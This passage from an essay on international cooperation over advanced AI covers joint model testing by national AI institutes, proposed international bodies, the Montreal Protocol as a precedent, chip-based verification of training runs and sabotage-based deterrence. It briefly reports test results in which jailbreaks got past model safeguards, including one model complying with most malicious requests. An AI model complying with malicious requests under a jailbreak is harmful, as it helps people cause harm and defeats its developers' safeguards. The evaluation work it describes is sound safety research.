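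In their first joint exercise, the member institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, how often it invented facts about a document, and its abilities in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes ran the same test changed the results. In 2025 they tested two more models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages that included Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. The institutes also found that they could not rely on another AI model to grade the answers unless people checked its work. A third exercise that year covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyberattacks.

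Each member pays its own staff, and all members gain a better way to test models. The first two exercises risked leaking little sensitive information because anyone could already download the models they tested. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about whether governments would let one another examine the most powerful unreleased models.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new name suits the group's work, which has mostly been measurement. It may also help keep a skeptical American government involved, though it commits the members to less.

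China, India and Russia were not members when the network took its new name. Since early 2025, China has had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several research institutions. Without China, the network covers most frontier AI development but excludes the rival whose accidents most worry the US government.

The American institute has tested Chinese models anyway. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the institute didn't need China's help. But it published the results in a comparison that promoted American AI, which gave DeepSeek a reason to dismiss them. If Chinese testers had helped choose the questions and had run the same tests on American models,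 both sides would have had more reason to accept the results.

### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that could do more. The table compares them with the two existing arrangements, using the paper where it addresses a question and inference elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Who gains | Who pays | What could leak | How cheating shows |
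|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both states, especially the victim | Each state, for its own office | Facts about the accident | The victim finds an incident that nobody reported |
| Joint testing | Members and anyone who reads the results | Each institute | Test methods and models' weak points | Others repeat the test |
| Commission on Frontier AI, which reviews the science | All states | Members | Little, if it uses published research | Members have little to cheat on |
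| Advanced AI Governance Organization, which sets and may enforce standards | Anyone a failure could harm | Developers, to comply; members, to inspect | Company and state secrets | Self-reports, audits or inspections |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, which spreads access to AI | States without a frontier developer | Richer members and donors | Powerful models | Monitoring of how recipients use them |
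| AI Safety Project, a joint research laboratory | Every developer that applies the findings | Members, in money, staff and computing power | Models and how developers train them | Members may quietly withhold their best people or findings |

The Commission would work like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers and 234 scientists from 66 countries. The Commission could help when two governments disagree about how dangerous a race is. But there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI than on the climate, and governments may try to influence the conclusions. Broad membership would make its reports more widely accepted, but a small group of specialists could produce them faster.

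Ho and colleagues cite aviation as one precedent for the Governance Organization. Many countries refuse flights from places that do not meet international safety standards, so a government that ignores the standards hurts its own airlines. States could likewise refuse to import AI from countries without certification. This would put pressure on a developer that wants foreign customers, but much less on a military program that sells nothing.

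The Collaborative would mainly offer benefits in return for joining, though useful models may also be dangerous. The Safety Project is the only one of the four designed mainly to produce safety knowledge that rivals could share.

### A joint laboratory

Ho and colleagues propose giving the Safety Project its own engineers, a lot of computing power and agreements that give it access to leading developers' models. Safety findings would be public. Members could jointly own other valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to pay instead of waiting for the published results.

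The project could take safety researchers away from where they are most useful. Someone who works at a frontier developer sees new models early, understands how the company trained them and can object when a colleague cuts corners. In an outside laboratory, the same person might work on older models and hear about problems later.

Suppose a researcher at one of four developers produces safety improvements worth 10 a year to that company. The company publishes some of the work, which is worth 3 to each of the other three, for a total of 19. If the researcher moves to the joint laboratory, the improvements are worth only 6 to each developer because the models there are older, but all four can use everything. The total is then 24, so the move is worthwhile. If poor access to models cut the researcher's output below 4.75, the total would fall below 19, so better access does more for the project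 than a larger staff.

But developers will be least willing to give access, because a visiting researcher could carry secrets to a competitor. Ho and colleagues suggest dividing information among teams and matching access to the task. Online access is enough for many tests. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but may not require the newest model. Researchers could also hold joint appointments at the project and a developer, which would reduce the loss of talent but create another way for secrets to leak.

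CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for such arrangements. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so members have little to leak. They also have few rules to cheat on, because CERN does not limit what they do at home. Even so, it ended most cooperation with Russia in November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine.

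ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer to the present problem because the United States, China and Russia are all members. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction costs and the other six members about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts. Every member has access to the resulting technology and trains its own industry in the process. Building a reactor this way is costly, and research is now scheduled to start in the 2030s. Because fusion power has no market yet, ITER's members can accept delays that competing AI developers could not.

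*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which one international laboratory would be the only organization allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race if it worked. But members would need to know that nobody was building a rival system elsewhere, which would turn a research project into an arms control agreement. A laboratory that only does safety research can survive one member's dishonesty, because the other members keep what they have learned even if they lose that member's contribution.

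### What the Montreal Protocol paid for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how payments and penalties can bring in countries that would rather stay out. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them do it. The fund pays only the added cost of giving up the gases. If a factory's new machines would cost $7 million with the old technology and $10 million with the new, the fund pays $3 million. Richer members contribute according to their share of the United Nations budget, and a committee of seven richer and seven poorer members decides how to spend the money. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with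 another $80 million to follow if China and India joined, which they did. For 2024 to 2026, members agreed on $965 million.

The protocol also made staying out expensive. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and they restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These measures grow stronger as more countries join. Suppose there are 100 countries, joining costs each of them 3, and an outsider loses trade worth 0.05 with every member. With 40 members, an outsider loses only 2, so it stays out. Once there are more than 60, joining is cheaper. If the fund pays 1 of the cost, that threshold falls to 40. The fund therefore helps most at the start, before there are enough members for the trade measures to persuade outsiders to join.

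Rich countries had little reason to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3,575 billion over many decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of $1,363 billion. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gained from cutting its own emissions whatever other countries did. An AI developer that slows down alone, by contrast, may simply lose its customers to a rival.

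The substances were also easier to give up. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. CFC products such as spray cans gave no state a military advantage. An AI developer asked to stop has no substitute to sell, and its government may fear that stopping would weaken national security. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 equals about eleven days of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. A fund of this size could pay for safety tests in poorer countries but could not compensate a frontier developer for stopping.

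Trade measures have another weakness here. The threat to cut off CFCs worked because a country could avoid it by joining the Montreal Protocol. The United States already restricts chip exports to China and has not offered to stop in return for restraint. If China expects the restrictions whether or not it signs an agreement, the restrictions give it no reason to sign.

Air measurements can reveal cheating on the Montreal Protocol. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of this banned gas had been rising since about 2012. The next year, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The problem was found without factory inspections, but it took about six years to come to light, a delay that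 rivals in AI could not tolerate.

### Checking a rival's promise

Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialized chips, which sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Most plans for verification between states start from these chips.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a method for checking large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the calculation to check whether the records matched the developer's account of the training. The developer would not have to publish the model or the data.

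Inspecting a random sample of chips can work well for detecting forbidden runs. If a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for such a run, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided those chips' records show the run. But inspectors would find nothing if the forbidden chips were in a building they did not know about, and they might never learn of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. American sales records also do not cover the Chinese-made chips that China increasingly uses.

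*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some rely on security features inside AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including protected whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to evade several methods at once. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would have an 87.5% chance of catching it. But engineers have yet to build some of the devices or test them against a determined government, so a treaty that relied on them today would be relying on unfinished technology.

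Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, it might need 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and a lower limit would cover many more ordinary data centers.

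Some promises are much easier to check than a limit on the speed of AI development. Suppose the United States and China agreed that every frontier model must pass a common test before release. Inspectors would need to confirm that the released model was the one the company tested. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. This would not reveal how the model works, but it would not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, which may be the most dangerous.

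Ho and colleagues expected states to resist stronger inspections for fear of both secret cheating and spying. Negotiators agreed, with difficulty, on inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons, which are easier to hide in ordinary laboratories. AI falls between these cases because the largest training runs are hard to hide, but the software and the people are easier to conceal.

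### Restraint through threats

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states may hold back even without trusting each other. If one country seemed close to an AI system that could dominate everyone else, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centers. Because countries would expect this, none would try to build such a system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To stabilize it, they propose making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections that use AI to protect secrets.

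Whether the threat is believable depends on what the attacker can see and reach. Suppose state B would lose 100 if state A gained a decisive advantage, and would lose 20 to retaliation if it attacked A's project. If the attack has a 60% chance of working, B has reason to attack only if it thinks the project is more than 33% likely to give A that advantage. If A spreads the work over many hidden sites and the attack's chance of success falls to 25%, B has to be more than 80% sure. If that chance falls below 20%, B would never attack, and the threat no longer restrains A.

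Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the danger appears. A government would therefore have to start a conflict based on a guess about another country's research. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis accepts the general idea but argues that the trigger Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize, AI that rapidly improves itself, may come too late and be too hard to see. He proposes an earlier limit that outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the approach later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mainly on the grounds that the alternatives look worse.

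The threat of sabotage could also damage safety work, because a country that fears it has reason to hide its data centers and keep foreign researchers out. An accident like the one in July could be mistaken for the first strike, so a working incident channel is more valuable under deterrence than without it.

Yet the same fear can make openness safer. In the example above, suppose A's project is harmless but B thinks it is 40% likely to give A a decisive advantage. An attack with a 60% chance of success would spare B an expected loss of 24, more than the 20 it would lose by attacking, so B attacks. If an inspection lowers B's estimate to 20%, an attack would spare it only 12, and B holds back. Even if the inspection also showed B where to strike and raised the chance of success to 90%, an attack would spare it only 18, so B would still hold back and A is safer allowing the inspection.
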